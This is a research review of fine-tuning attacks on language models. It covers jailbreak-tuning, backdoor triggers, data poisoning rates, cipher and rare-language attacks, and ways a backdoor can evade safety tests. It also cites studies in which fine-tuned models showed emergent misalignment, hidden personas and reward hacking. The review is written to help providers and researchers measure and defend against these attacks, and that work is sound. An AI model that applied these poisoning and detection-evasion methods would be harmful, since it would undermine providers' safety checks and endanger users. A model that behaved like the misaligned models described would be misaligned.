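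Murphy and colleagues hypothesize that the model's strength matters, but the small models also differ from the closed ones in other ways. The researchers controlled the whole training process for the small models, whereas the provider ran it for most of the others. They also turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning during training and testing.

In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, by contrast, the answer depends on the baseline. With the trigger present, Qi and colleagues' backdoored model gave harmful answers less often than the model trained on harmful examples alone, so by that comparison the backdoor made the attack less severe. But it gave them far more often than the model trained on harmful examples and refusals without a trigger, so the backdoor made the attack much more severe when both models had been trained on refusals.

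Those two models may not have been trained on the same refusals, so the size of the second gap is approximate. But the trigger seems to have restored much of the severity that the refusals removed.

This gain differs in kind from the one on GPT-4, where adding the trigger increased the score even though neither dataset contained refusals for it to get around. GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly have shown such a gain, since harmful examples alone had already brought its rate of harmful answers close to the maximum.

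The right baseline depends on whether the attacker needs to avoid detection. An attacker with an open-weight model has nobody to deceive, and would compare a backdoor with the strongest attack that has no trigger. An attacker who must get past a safety test would compare it with other attacks that pass. The backdoored model is then the more severe option, because a model trained only on harmful examples would fail the test. If the attacker wanted both the gain seen on GPT-4 and the protection from detection that refusals provide, the GPT-3.5 result suggests that the refusals could make the attack somewhat less severe.

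### Backdoors and emergent misalignment

Murphy and colleagues see support for their finding in Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which is about a different kind of harm. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in many unrelated situations. In the central experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code.

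In the backdoor version, the model was trained to respond with insecure code when a request contained a trigger and with secure code otherwise. It almost never gave misaligned answers without the trigger, which made the behaviour harder to find. With the trigger, it gave misaligned answers more often than a model trained on insecure code with no trigger. Murphy and colleagues describe the difference as far greater misalignment in the presence of a backdoor.

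Emergent misalignment differs from answering harmful requests, though. In the usual fine-tuning attack, the user asks for something harmful and the model provides it, so the harmful intention is the user's. In emergent misalignment, the user asks an ordinary question, such as how to make money quickly, and the model introduces the harm. A model could do either without the other. It might explain how to commit fraud whenever asked but otherwise be pleasant and truthful, or it might refuse that request and then express a wish to dominate humanity.

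The measurements differ accordingly. The standard test for emergent misalignment uses eight open-ended questions, samples many answers to each and reports the share that a judge model considers misaligned. It does not measure how useful the answers would be to a criminal, which is part of what StrongREJECT is designed to assess. The backdoor result is therefore evidence that a trigger can strengthen a trained behaviour in general, but it is not a second measurement of the effect on GPT-4o and GPT-4.

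More recent experiments show that hiding misbehaviour and strengthening it are separate effects, and one can occur without the other. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding examples, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The model had learned to associate the misbehaviour with features of the training examples, which then acted as a trigger that nobody had designed.

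The harmless data in these mixtures made misalignment harder to detect with ordinary questions, but no worse than in a model trained on insecure code alone. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that adding harmless data often removes misalignment on ordinary questions and also reduces it when a cue is present. Mixtures with more insecure code generally produced more misalignment under the coding prompt.

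Another of their experiments bears more directly on the claim about severity. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that gives it a Hitler persona when a question includes a particular formatting instruction. The models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name in that format. The researchers then trained ten more models with an additional cue, a system prompt about playing unexpected characters. Nine of the ten almost never claimed the persona when tested without this cue, but with it they did so in nearly 100% of answers, far more often than the models trained without the cue.

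The cue appears to have made the trained behaviour both better hidden and stronger. However, the cue was a request for something close to the behaviour itself, so its meaning probably contributed to the effect, as it might with a style cue. The cue also had little effect on broader misalignment, which appeared in 13% of answers with the cue and 11% in the models trained without it. Results also varied widely between training runs. Under a related system prompt, some models never claimed the persona and others claimed it in up to 90% of answers, although only the random seed differed between them. Variation this large could create or hide a difference between two attacks if each is tested with a single training run.

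## How do stronger jailbreak prompts combine with fine-tuning?

A jailbreak prompt that barely affects an untuned model can become highly effective after an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that contain it. In Murphy and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, scores were highest when the same prompt appeared in both training and testing. Prompts that work better on an untuned model also tend to work better in jailbreak-tuning, though few data points support this and there are exceptions.

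FAR.AI, the non-profit research institute behind the study, had already claimed in 2024 that jailbreak-tuning was far more powerful than normal fine-tuning or jailbreak prompts alone. Its post, *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, adds that models learn jailbreak-tuning faster and from less data. But a combined attack can be stronger than either method alone simply because their effects add up. Researchers have to compare four conditions to find out whether the two methods also reinforce each other.

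### Separating the prompt's effect in training from its effect in testing

In all four conditions, the attacker trains the model on harmful examples. The conditions differ only in where the jailbreak prompt appears:

| | Tested without the prompt | Tested with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the prompt | S(neither), which is raw harmful tuning | S(test only) |
| Trained with the prompt | S(training only) | S(both), which is jailbreak-tuning |

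Here S is the average StrongREJECT score. The interaction between the two uses of the prompt is

S(both) − S(training only) − S(test only) + S(neither)

The same quantity is easier to interpret when written as a difference between two differences:

[S(both) − S(training only)] − [S(test only) − S(neither)]

The first bracket is how much the prompt raises the score of a model trained with it, and the second is how much it raises the score of a model trained without it. A positive interaction means the prompt raises the score more for the model trained with it. If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up, and if it is negative, their combined effect is less than their sum.

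For example, suppose a model fine-tuned on harmful data without the jailbreak prompt scores 0.10, and adding the prompt at test time raises its score to 0.25. A second model, fine-tuned with the prompt, scores 0.10 without it at test time and 0.60 with it. The interaction is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. If the effects were only additive, the second model would have scored 0.25 with the prompt.

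The interaction measures how much the harmful behaviour depends on the prompt, so a positive interaction does not by itself mean that the attack is more severe. The gain in severity is S(both) − S(neither). Qi and colleagues' backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it, while the model given raw harmful tuning, with no backdoor, did so for 91.8%. Nobody reported how the trigger affected this second model. If it had no effect, the interaction would be 63.3 − 4.2 − 91.8 + 91.8 = 59.1 percentage points, even though the backdoor made the attack weaker.

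The scale has a maximum of 1, so if raw harmful tuning already scores 0.85, a prompt can add at most 0.15. The comparison is therefore most informative when raw harmful tuning does only moderate damage.

### The four conditions on GPT-4

Murphy and colleagues tested all four conditions on GPT-4 with one competing-objectives prompt, at poisoning rates of up to 2%. Jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack. Adding the prompt in testing also raised a model's score after raw harmful tuning, but by less. The model trained with the prompt scored about the same when tested without it.

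These results imply a positive interaction between using the jailbreak prompt in training and using it in testing. The score was higher with the prompt in both than with the prompt in testing only, and training with the prompt did little to raise the score on plain requests. The researchers show this comparison as a graph without exact values, but their other results put an upper limit on the interaction. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, after three epochs, jailbreak-tuning scored 0.36 and raw harmful tuning scored 0.03. Adding the prompt in testing raised the score for raw harmful tuning above 0.03, so the interaction must have been less than 0.36.

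Jailbreak-tuning changed the model's responses to plain requests only slightly, so the jailbreak prompt also acted as a trigger. The harmless training data, mostly book passages, did not teach the model to refuse plain requests. The model seems to have kept refusing them because training on requests with the prompt had little effect on its responses to requests without it. An attacker may therefore get some stealth from jailbreak-tuning without training for it.

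That evidence comes from one prompt on one model. In the main comparison of seven closed models, the researchers did not test any jailbreak-tuned model without its prompt, so their results can't be used to calculate how the prompt and fine-tuning interact.

A jailbreak-tuned model that refuses plain requests might still respond to prompts that the attacker never used, which would give an auditor more chances to find the problem. Inoculation prompting, a training method meant as a safeguard, relies on a similar effect. Developers who train on data with an unwanted trait add an instruction that asks for the trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model, which makes the trait less likely to appear. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that other prompts could still bring out the trait fairly easily. After training on insecure code with such an instruction, one model still showed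 emergent misalignment when its system prompt said that it wrote secure code.

### How much did the prompt add?

After three epochs at a 0.5% poisoning rate, jailbreak-tuning with the competing-objectives prompt lowered GPT-4's refusal rate by 43 percentage points compared with raw harmful tuning, and raised the average score by 0.32. The prompt raised the score by 0.24 to 0.51 at every higher poisoning rate and every epoch that Murphy and colleagues report.

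When the training data contained no harmful examples to attach the prompt to, the prompt reduced refusals by only 2 points and raised the score by at most 0.01. This comparison presumably shows the prompt's effect on a model fine-tuned only on harmless data. On GPT-4, the prompt alone added almost nothing and a small amount of harmful data alone produced a score of 0.03, but the two together produced 0.36.

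Most of the increase came from fewer refusals. The jailbreak-tuned model answered 47.9% of requests, and its answers scored 0.75 on average (0.36 / 0.479). The few answers given after raw harmful tuning averaged about 0.6. If answer quality had stayed at that level, the overall average would have been about 0.28 instead of 0.36. Better answers may account for the difference, although the figure of 0.6 is uncertain.

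### Does a prompt's strength alone predict its strength in training?

Murphy and colleagues also compared each jailbreak prompt's score on an untuned model with its score after jailbreak-tuning. The untuned scores ranged from 0 to roughly 0.5. On the seven closed models, prompts that scored higher before tuning generally scored higher afterward too. The pattern remained when the researchers removed prompts that scored exactly zero before tuning.

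The study used only nine jailbreak prompts, three of the competing-objectives type and six of the mismatched-generalisation type, which is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the measured correlation on one model were 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93, or from almost no relationship to a very close one. Testing seven models helps less than it might seem to, because each was tested with the same prompts.

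Many of the scores without fine-tuning were also close to zero. If a model refuses every request under two prompts, both score zero, even if one brought the model much closer to answering. Murphy and colleagues caution that few of their prompts were very effective without fine-tuning, so the trend depends heavily on those few.

The correlation could also arise because some prompts make answers worse, not because the two ways of weakening refusals are linked. For example, asking for a reply in a cipher lowers the quality of an untuned model's answers and probably still does so after tuning. This would lower the prompt's score in both settings and produce a positive correlation, even if its ability to overcome refusals in one setting were unrelated to its ability in the other. Comparing prompts within a single family, or comparing refusal rates instead of scores, would help separate the two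 explanations.

Research on inoculation prompting offers a partial parallel. Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) measured how strongly various instructions brought out an unwanted behaviour before training, and then how well training with those instructions reduced the behaviour when they were absent. Most instructions that brought out a lot of the behaviour also worked well in training, but three that produced a great deal of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) worked poorly. Conversely, in an experiment on reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, one prompt brought out none of the behaviour beforehand and still worked well. The parallel is only partial because an attacker wants harmful behaviour to become stronger when the prompt is present. The studies agree only that testing a prompt before training gives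 some indication of its effect in training.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared models rather than prompts to test whether models that resist prompt attacks also resist tampering. Their main test used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge. Some tampering attacks, including fine-tuning on harmless text, tended to work better on the models where prompt attacks worked better. Fine-tuning meant to recover the forgotten knowledge did not follow this pattern, but the better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

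Che and colleagues then repeated the comparison on nine models, most of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than jailbreak prompts, but the damage from one did not clearly correlate with the damage from the other, which they attribute to the small number of models. A model's resistance to jailbreak prompts is therefore poor evidence that it would resist harmful fine-tuning.

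### A cue that beat a jailbreak prompt

The results for the neutral-context cue seem to contradict the idea that stronger prompts make stronger training cues. This style cue does not work as a jailbreak, yet on GPT-4 it scored 0.46 after three epochs, compared with 0.36 for the competing-objectives prompt, and it was still 0.10 ahead after four and five epochs.

That lead might not reflect a real difference. The gap in refusals after three epochs (39.2% compared with 52.1%) is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 18 points with 60 test prompts per cue if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The later epochs add little independent evidence, and a second run of each attack could reverse the order.

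Even if the lead is real, it may not contradict the correlation. The competing-objectives prompt had almost no effect on GPT-4 without harmful training, so both cues were probably close to zero on the measure that is supposed to predict their strength. If so, the correlation gives no reason to expect either cue to be stronger. The result does show that an attacker doesn't need a working jailbreak prompt, because a bland instruction that an untuned model handles normally can, after training, do about as well as one designed to overcome refusals.

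### Which kinds of prompt work best?

On the larger set of models, competing-objectives prompts were the only kind of cue that consistently scored near the maximum, at 0.8 or more. Murphy and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for each attack's rank among the ten they tested, allowing for the likelihood that the best-scoring attack in a sample benefited from some luck. At 95% confidence, competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku and among the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

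These prompts also kept an advantage over raw harmful tuning on the small open models, where the year trigger gave no consistent advantage. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranked competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning first among nine attacks on open models, but only by a small margin.

Mismatched-generalisation prompts often removed refusals without producing good answers. The clearest case is again GPT-4 at the 0.5% poisoning rate. After three epochs, the model trained with a cipher refused 52.9% of requests and the model trained with the competing-objectives prompt refused 52.1%, but their average scores were 0.20 and 0.36. Over only the requests each model answered, the averages were 0.42 (0.20 / 0.471) for the cipher model and 0.75 for the other.

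At higher poisoning rates, the lower quality of the cipher answers could cancel out all the benefit of fewer refusals. After four epochs at a 2% poisoning rate, the cipher model's refusal rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of the model given raw harmful tuning, but its average StrongREJECT score was no higher. A provider that measured only refusals would have judged the cipher attack more severe.

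Murphy and colleagues found the same pattern with rare languages on other models. They tested four languages, and many of the resulting models scored much lower than expected from their refusal rates. This is probably because models write less well in languages and ciphers that are uncommon in their training data. A judge model may also have more trouble with such answers, so the scores could exaggerate the loss of quality.

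Some models could not use a cipher reliably. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, appeared unable to learn one even when all of its training examples were harmful. An earlier attack by Halawi and colleagues first taught GPT-4 a cipher through four rounds of harmless fine-tuning. A last round then added harmful examples in code and refusals of uncoded requests. Murphy and colleagues compared this attack with jailbreak-tuning on the same harmful requests, and jailbreak-tuning with a competing-objectives prompt produced a significantly more harmful model. However, the cipher attack hides the harmful text from anyone who reads the training data.

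The poor quality of these answers may be temporary. Murphy and colleagues point out that models that handle ciphers and rare languages better would lose less quality when answering in them. The mismatch could then become more dangerous, unless developers extend safety training to these forms of text.

### Does the attacked model keep its general ability?

An attacker gains little from a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer capable enough to be useful. Three of the four OpenAI models kept about the same MMLU accuracy after jailbreak-tuning.

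The test seems to have covered the models while their cues were active, since the researchers had to deal with different cues changing how the models presented their answers. This matters because an attacker will use the model with the cue. The test omits the cipher because the models applied it inconsistently and its shifted letters could make a wrong multiple-choice answer look correct. The results therefore leave out one of the attacks most likely to have reduced performance.

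With 570 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a small loss of ability but not a large one.

Such a collapse may not be visible in a harmfulness score alone. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B using the training settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. Their main comparison therefore excludes any attack that reduces accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. Murphy and colleagues set no such limit, but their MMLU results make it unlikely that jailbreak-tuning's high scores came from models that had lost most of their knowledge.

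### Could a better prompt replace the fine-tuning?

The jailbreak prompts in the main comparison were fairly weak without fine-tuning, so Murphy and colleagues also tried stronger ones on six untuned models. Four rewrote the request to be more persuasive, one used random variations of it, and another had a language model rewrite the request and place it inside a different task. None scored as high as 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on any other model, while competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more.

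The comparison may underestimate prompt attacks, because the researchers ran each one only once per request. The method based on random variations depends on repetition. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. Repetition might also strengthen jailbreak-tuning, though there is less room for improvement when the first attempt usually works. An attacker who has already fine-tuned the model also avoids making repeated attempts and picking out the successful one.

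The study did not include fine-tuning a model on harmful examples that contain these stronger prompts. Doing so would be a useful test of the correlation because it would add data points where there are now very few. If these prompts did no better in training than weak ones, the apparent link between a prompt's strength as a jailbreak and its strength in fine-tuning would look much less general.

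### Using prompt tests to choose which weaknesses to examine

Testing a prompt is much cheaper than fine-tuning a model with it. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of $50 for each fine-tuning job on a closed model, and each job took 1.5 to 4 hours. At that price, trying 200 prompts in jailbreak-tuning would cost a provider $10,000 and take 300 to 800 hours of training time. The provider could instead run all 200 on the untuned model, using 60 harmful requests for each, and score the 12,000 answers. Fine-tuning with only the ten strongest prompts would then cost $500. Attackers could screen prompts the same way, and a provider could use the results to decide which attacks to cover in adversarial training, where a model learns to resist examples of known attacks.

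The value of this method depends on the true correlation between a prompt's strength in the screening test and its strength in jailbreak-tuning. If both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.7, the top 5% of prompts in the screening test would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in jailbreak-tuning. With a correlation of 0.3, they would average only about 0.6 above it, and the provider would miss many of the most dangerous prompts.

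Even a strong correlation would not help with cues that have no effect before fine-tuning. A list of unrelated words or a request for a formal tone would score close to zero in the test run before fine-tuning, so the provider would never select it. The provider should therefore also fine-tune models on a random sample of low-scoring cues to see how often the test misses a serious weakness.

The test is harder to use on safety-trained models, which refuse so often that many prompts score zero. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits in untuned models, possibly because the models were refusing. The researchers therefore generated ten rephrasings of one prompt and chose the most effective.

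A provider has other options because it controls the model. It could measure the probability that an answer begins with compliance, which can vary even when every completed answer is a refusal. It could also fine-tune the model once on raw harmful data and test all 200 prompts on the result, whose weaker refusals might reveal differences between prompts that don't appear in the original model. Murphy and colleagues' results don't show whether either measure would predict jailbreak-tuning better than the untuned score does.

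A provider testing a model that may have been attacked needs to know which prompts are likely to activate the hidden behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined this in Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, after inoculated training on two behaviours. The prompts that most strongly brought a behaviour back also produced internal activations closer to those in the original training context. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, and the method requires some idea of what the training context was. A fine-tuning provider holds the customer's data, so it could compare activations on candidate prompts with those on the training examples and test the closest matches first.

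## How do the amount of harmful data, the training and the model change the effect?

A cue adds most to the severity of a fine-tuning attack when harmful tuning without one would do only moderate damage. With very little harmful training, the attack achieves little with or without a cue. Heavy training on only harmful examples removes most refusals without a cue, and in the largest comparison so far, adding a backdoor trigger to such training gave no advantage.

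### Very light and very heavy training

Murphy and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data and the training settings on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two small models on which the year trigger had no consistent advantage. They put 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples into a dataset of 5,000, for poisoning rates of 0.2% to 2%. They combined each rate with five learning rates and scored the model after each of five epochs, which gave 20 training runs and 100 scores per attack on each model. The attacks were raw harmful tuning, the year trigger and two competing-objectives prompts. As a baseline, they also trained on harmless examples alone.

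Harmfulness scores generally rose with the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of epochs. All the attacks scored about the same with very light or very heavy training, but in between, the competing-objectives prompts produced models that were significantly more harmful than the others. Training on harmless examples alone had a small effect that hardly varied with the learning rate or the number of epochs, so most of the damage came from the harmful examples.

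A simple curve shows why a useful cue could look useless at both ends. Suppose the score S depends on the effective amount of harmful training, d, like this:

S(d) = d² / (1 + d²)

Suppose also that adding a cue has the same effect as doubling d. Then:

| Training | d without the cue | Score without the cue | Score with the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
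| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Very heavy | 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The formula is only an illustration, but other S-shaped curves give a similar pattern. A researcher who tried only moderate training would report that the cue doubles the severity of the attack, while one who tested the same cue with only very heavy training would report almost no effect.

If a cue speeds up the learning of harmful behaviour but doesn't raise the maximum, raw harmful tuning should catch up with jailbreak-tuning given enough training. The results for GPT-4 fit this only in part. At a 2% poisoning rate, jailbreak-tuning with a competing-objectives prompt scored 0.51 higher than raw harmful tuning after three epochs, but only 0.24 higher after four and 0.27 higher after five. Raw harmful tuning may have been catching up, although a fall in the jailbreak-tuned model's score could also have narrowed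 the gap. At a 0.5% rate, the lead stayed between 0.32 and 0.39 throughout, so extra epochs did not make up for a shortage of harmful examples.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that competing-objectives prompts are especially powerful when the attacker has little data, little computing power or few chances to try different settings. They also report that as few as ten harmful examples can remove almost all refusals.

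### The number of poisoned examples or their share?

The dataset in these sweeps always had 5,000 examples, so raising the poisoning rate tenfold also raised the number of harmful examples tenfold, and either could have caused the rise in scores. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the usual contrasting examples (compliant answers with the trigger and an equal number of refusals without it) and added between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples.

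How often the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the harmless data a hundredfold made very little difference. The researchers repeated each setting five times and found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. The Llama models still refused most harmful requests without the trigger, including those with a similar but incorrect trigger.

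Two datasets with the same number of poisoned examples show how much the poisoning rate can vary:

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful requests with refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned examples | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoning rate | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Weight updates in one epoch | 38 | 3,132 |
| Poisoned examples per update, on average | 2.6 | 0.03 |

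The number of updates is based on a batch size of 32, as in the Llama experiments. The results of Souly and colleagues imply that the attack would work about equally well on both datasets, even though the share of poisoned examples is about 83 times lower in the larger one. In one epoch, the model trains on each poisoned example once, regardless of the dataset's size, and each one pushes the weights towards complying when the trigger is present. The harmless examples contain neither the trigger nor a harmful request, so they presumably do little to reverse that push.

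In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a partly pre-trained model switch from English to German. Further training on clean data slowly weakened it. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same update, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning depends partly on how many separate updates include poisoned data.

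Souly's fine-tuning experiments record only whether the model complied, not how useful its answers were, and they don't compare fine-tuning that adds a backdoor with harmful fine-tuning without one. They therefore show how many examples a backdoor needs, but not whether it makes the attack more severe.

The number of harmful examples an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour and the model. Bowen and colleagues trained four GPT models on a dataset of 5,000 examples, up to 100 of which contained vulnerable code tied to a calendar year. Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor even moderately well, and only with all 100 examples.

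A poisoning rate means little without the size of the dataset. A rate of 0.2% is 10 examples in Murphy and colleagues' sweeps, but it would be 200 in a dataset of 100,000. Their results at low rates may reflect the small number of harmful examples rather than their low proportion.

The content of the harmless data also matters. Murphy and colleagues compared the usual book passages with a dataset that repeated one nearly meaningless exchange, testing both on four closed models. The repetitive data generally made GPT-4o mini more harmful than the book passages did, while the book passages tended to have the stronger effect on GPT-4o and the two Gemini Flash models. The size of the difference varied greatly between jailbreak prompts.

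### From 2% harmful data to 100%

Murphy and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmful data alone and compared the results with those at the usual 2%. Removing the harmless data raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by around 50 percentage points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's by only 10 to 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already close to the maximum score at 2%, so its score had less room to rise.

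The researchers suggest that Gemini 1.5 Flash learns the harmful behaviour more slowly and so gains more from extra training data. This explanation implies that the fully harmful dataset contained more harmful examples than the 2% dataset. If it did, the test can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their proportion.

Hossain and colleagues isolate the effect of the number of harmful examples more clearly. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used only harmful examples and increased the number from 64 to 3,000. Across 70 trials with each dataset, the best StrongREJECT score rose from around 0.63 to around 0.7. Nearly 50 times as much harmful data raised the best score only modestly, as one would expect when an attack is already strong.

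### When the attacker can choose the best settings

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, tests open-weight models under conditions that favour the attacker, who controls the weights and can keep trying until an attack works. Its main comparison covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families. They include base models, chat models and five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had modified to resist attack.

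The researchers ran nine attacks on each model. Six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless book passages, and one changed its internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights. Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples, and the six harmful ones included no harmless data.

For each pairing of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings such as learning rate, length of training and prompt format. The researchers took the highest StrongREJECT score from the trials in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro accuracy. They didn't run this search for the ninth attack because each run needed seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run.

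The mean scores for the six harmful fine-tuning attacks were:

| Attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing-objectives prompt | 0.84 |
| Raw harmful tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| Raw harmful tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, year trigger | 0.79 |
| Harmful tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, neutral-context style cue | 0.76 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. The three jailbreak-tuning attacks used LoRA, so the fairest comparison is with the LoRA score of 0.81. Compared with that, the competing-objectives prompt raised the score by 0.03, while the year trigger lowered it by 0.02 and the style cue by 0.05. The competing-objectives prompt had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models.

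These results show that backdoors do not always make attacks more severe. The year trigger gave no advantage on average, even though this version also trained the model to begin its answers with a compliant sentence. The neutral-context cue scored much higher than raw harmful tuning on GPT-4, but lower here. Raw harmful tuning already scored 0.81, which may have left too little room for either cue to raise the score and made a doubling like the one on GPT-4o impossible.

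Hossain and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for these means, so the small deficits are not good evidence that triggers weaken an attack. The benchmark also differs from the earlier experiments by using only harmful data, smaller models and the best of many settings. Using only harmful data may not fully explain why triggers didn't help, since a list of unrelated words still helped on Gemini 1.5 Pro when all the training examples were harmful.

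Comparing only the best of 40 settings can hide a trigger's advantage. Suppose raw harmful tuning works very well with one setting in ten, and a trigger raises that to five in ten. If the trials were independent, the chance that at least one of 40 would work very well is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, without the trigger and almost 100% with it. The best scores would look the same, although an attacker with only one attempt would be five times as likely to succeed with the trigger.

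There is little reason to expect a backdoor trigger to increase severity when an attacker has an open-weight model and time to experiment. An increase is more plausible when the attacker uses a fine-tuning API, where they must use few harmful examples and each attempt costs money.

### Does the effect grow with model size?

Murphy and colleagues suspect that triggers help more on stronger models, which would explain the difference between their large closed models and the two small open ones. Hossain and colleagues have begun testing larger open models, but without a trigger. They ran raw harmful tuning with LoRA on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 64 harmful examples and 30 settings per model. They also tried the competing-objectives prompt on Qwen3-32B.

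| Attack | Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw harmful tuning, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Raw harmful tuning, Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

The larger models were at least about as vulnerable as the smaller ones. On Qwen3, the prompt's lead over raw harmful tuning fell from 0.08 to 0.02, whereas one would expect it to rise if cues became more useful as models grew. But this result comes from one pair of models with scores close to the maximum, and the training data and the number of settings differed from those in the main comparison. A better test of Murphy and colleagues' idea would use a backdoor trigger on several sizes of the same model, at a poisoning rate where raw harmful tuning does only moderate damage.

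According to Bowen and colleagues, the evidence before their 2024 study was mixed on how model size affects vulnerability to harmful data in general. In one experiment on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the two larger models learned a planted error almost perfectly, while the smallest learned it only 40% of the time. In another experiment on the same models, the largest was the least affected.

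Bowen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They subtracted each model's score before training from its score afterwards, and used a regression to estimate how this difference changed with size:

learned score = (effect of the model series) + (effect of the poisoning rate) + β log N

Here N is the number of parameters. For models trained on harmful requests with compliant answers, β was 0.063 (standard error 0.020) after five epochs. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the amount learned by about 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.24).

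The trend was weakest for the dataset most relevant to backdoors, in which whether the code was secure depended on the year. For this dataset, β was 0.024 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The result became significant when the researchers excluded Gemma 2, a series of open models from Google.

Larger Gemma 2 models seemed to be less vulnerable than smaller ones. The estimated probability of this reversed trend was about 96% for the harmful-request dataset after five epochs, corrected for having singled out the most unusual series. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one, could be responsible. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust, since it was more vulnerable than other models of about the same size.

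Part of the general trend may come from better answers rather than fewer refusals, because StrongREJECT measures both. Hossain and colleagues compared two Qwen3 base models after malicious attacks. The model with 0.6 billion parameters refused about as often as the one with 8 billion (12% and 10%), but its average score was lower (0.76 and 0.84) because its answers were less specific and less convincing.

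In their pre-training experiments, Souly and colleagues also found no sign that larger models are harder to poison. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish in response to a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Larger models could therefore be poisoned with a much smaller share of their training data. The backdoor produced gibberish rather than harmful answers, so the experiments did not measure how severe a jailbreak backdoor would be.

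### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Murphy and colleagues say that newer models appear to be becoming more vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. Their clearest example is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash at the 2% poisoning rate. However, much of this difference seems to depend on the proportion of harmful data. When all the data was harmful, the gap between the two models' scores was 30 to 40 points smaller, because the older model's score rose more. The newer model may learn more quickly from a small number of harmful examples without being much more harmful than the older one after a strong attack.

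Age is also hard to separate from other differences between models. A newer model may be larger or more capable, have had different safety training, or respond differently to the provider's default fine-tuning settings. Murphy and colleagues base their claim about age on comparisons among a few models and do not estimate a trend by release date. The differences between models also depend on the attack. Scores varied widely between models after raw harmful tuning but were often closer together after jailbreak-tuning, and the researchers say they don't know why.

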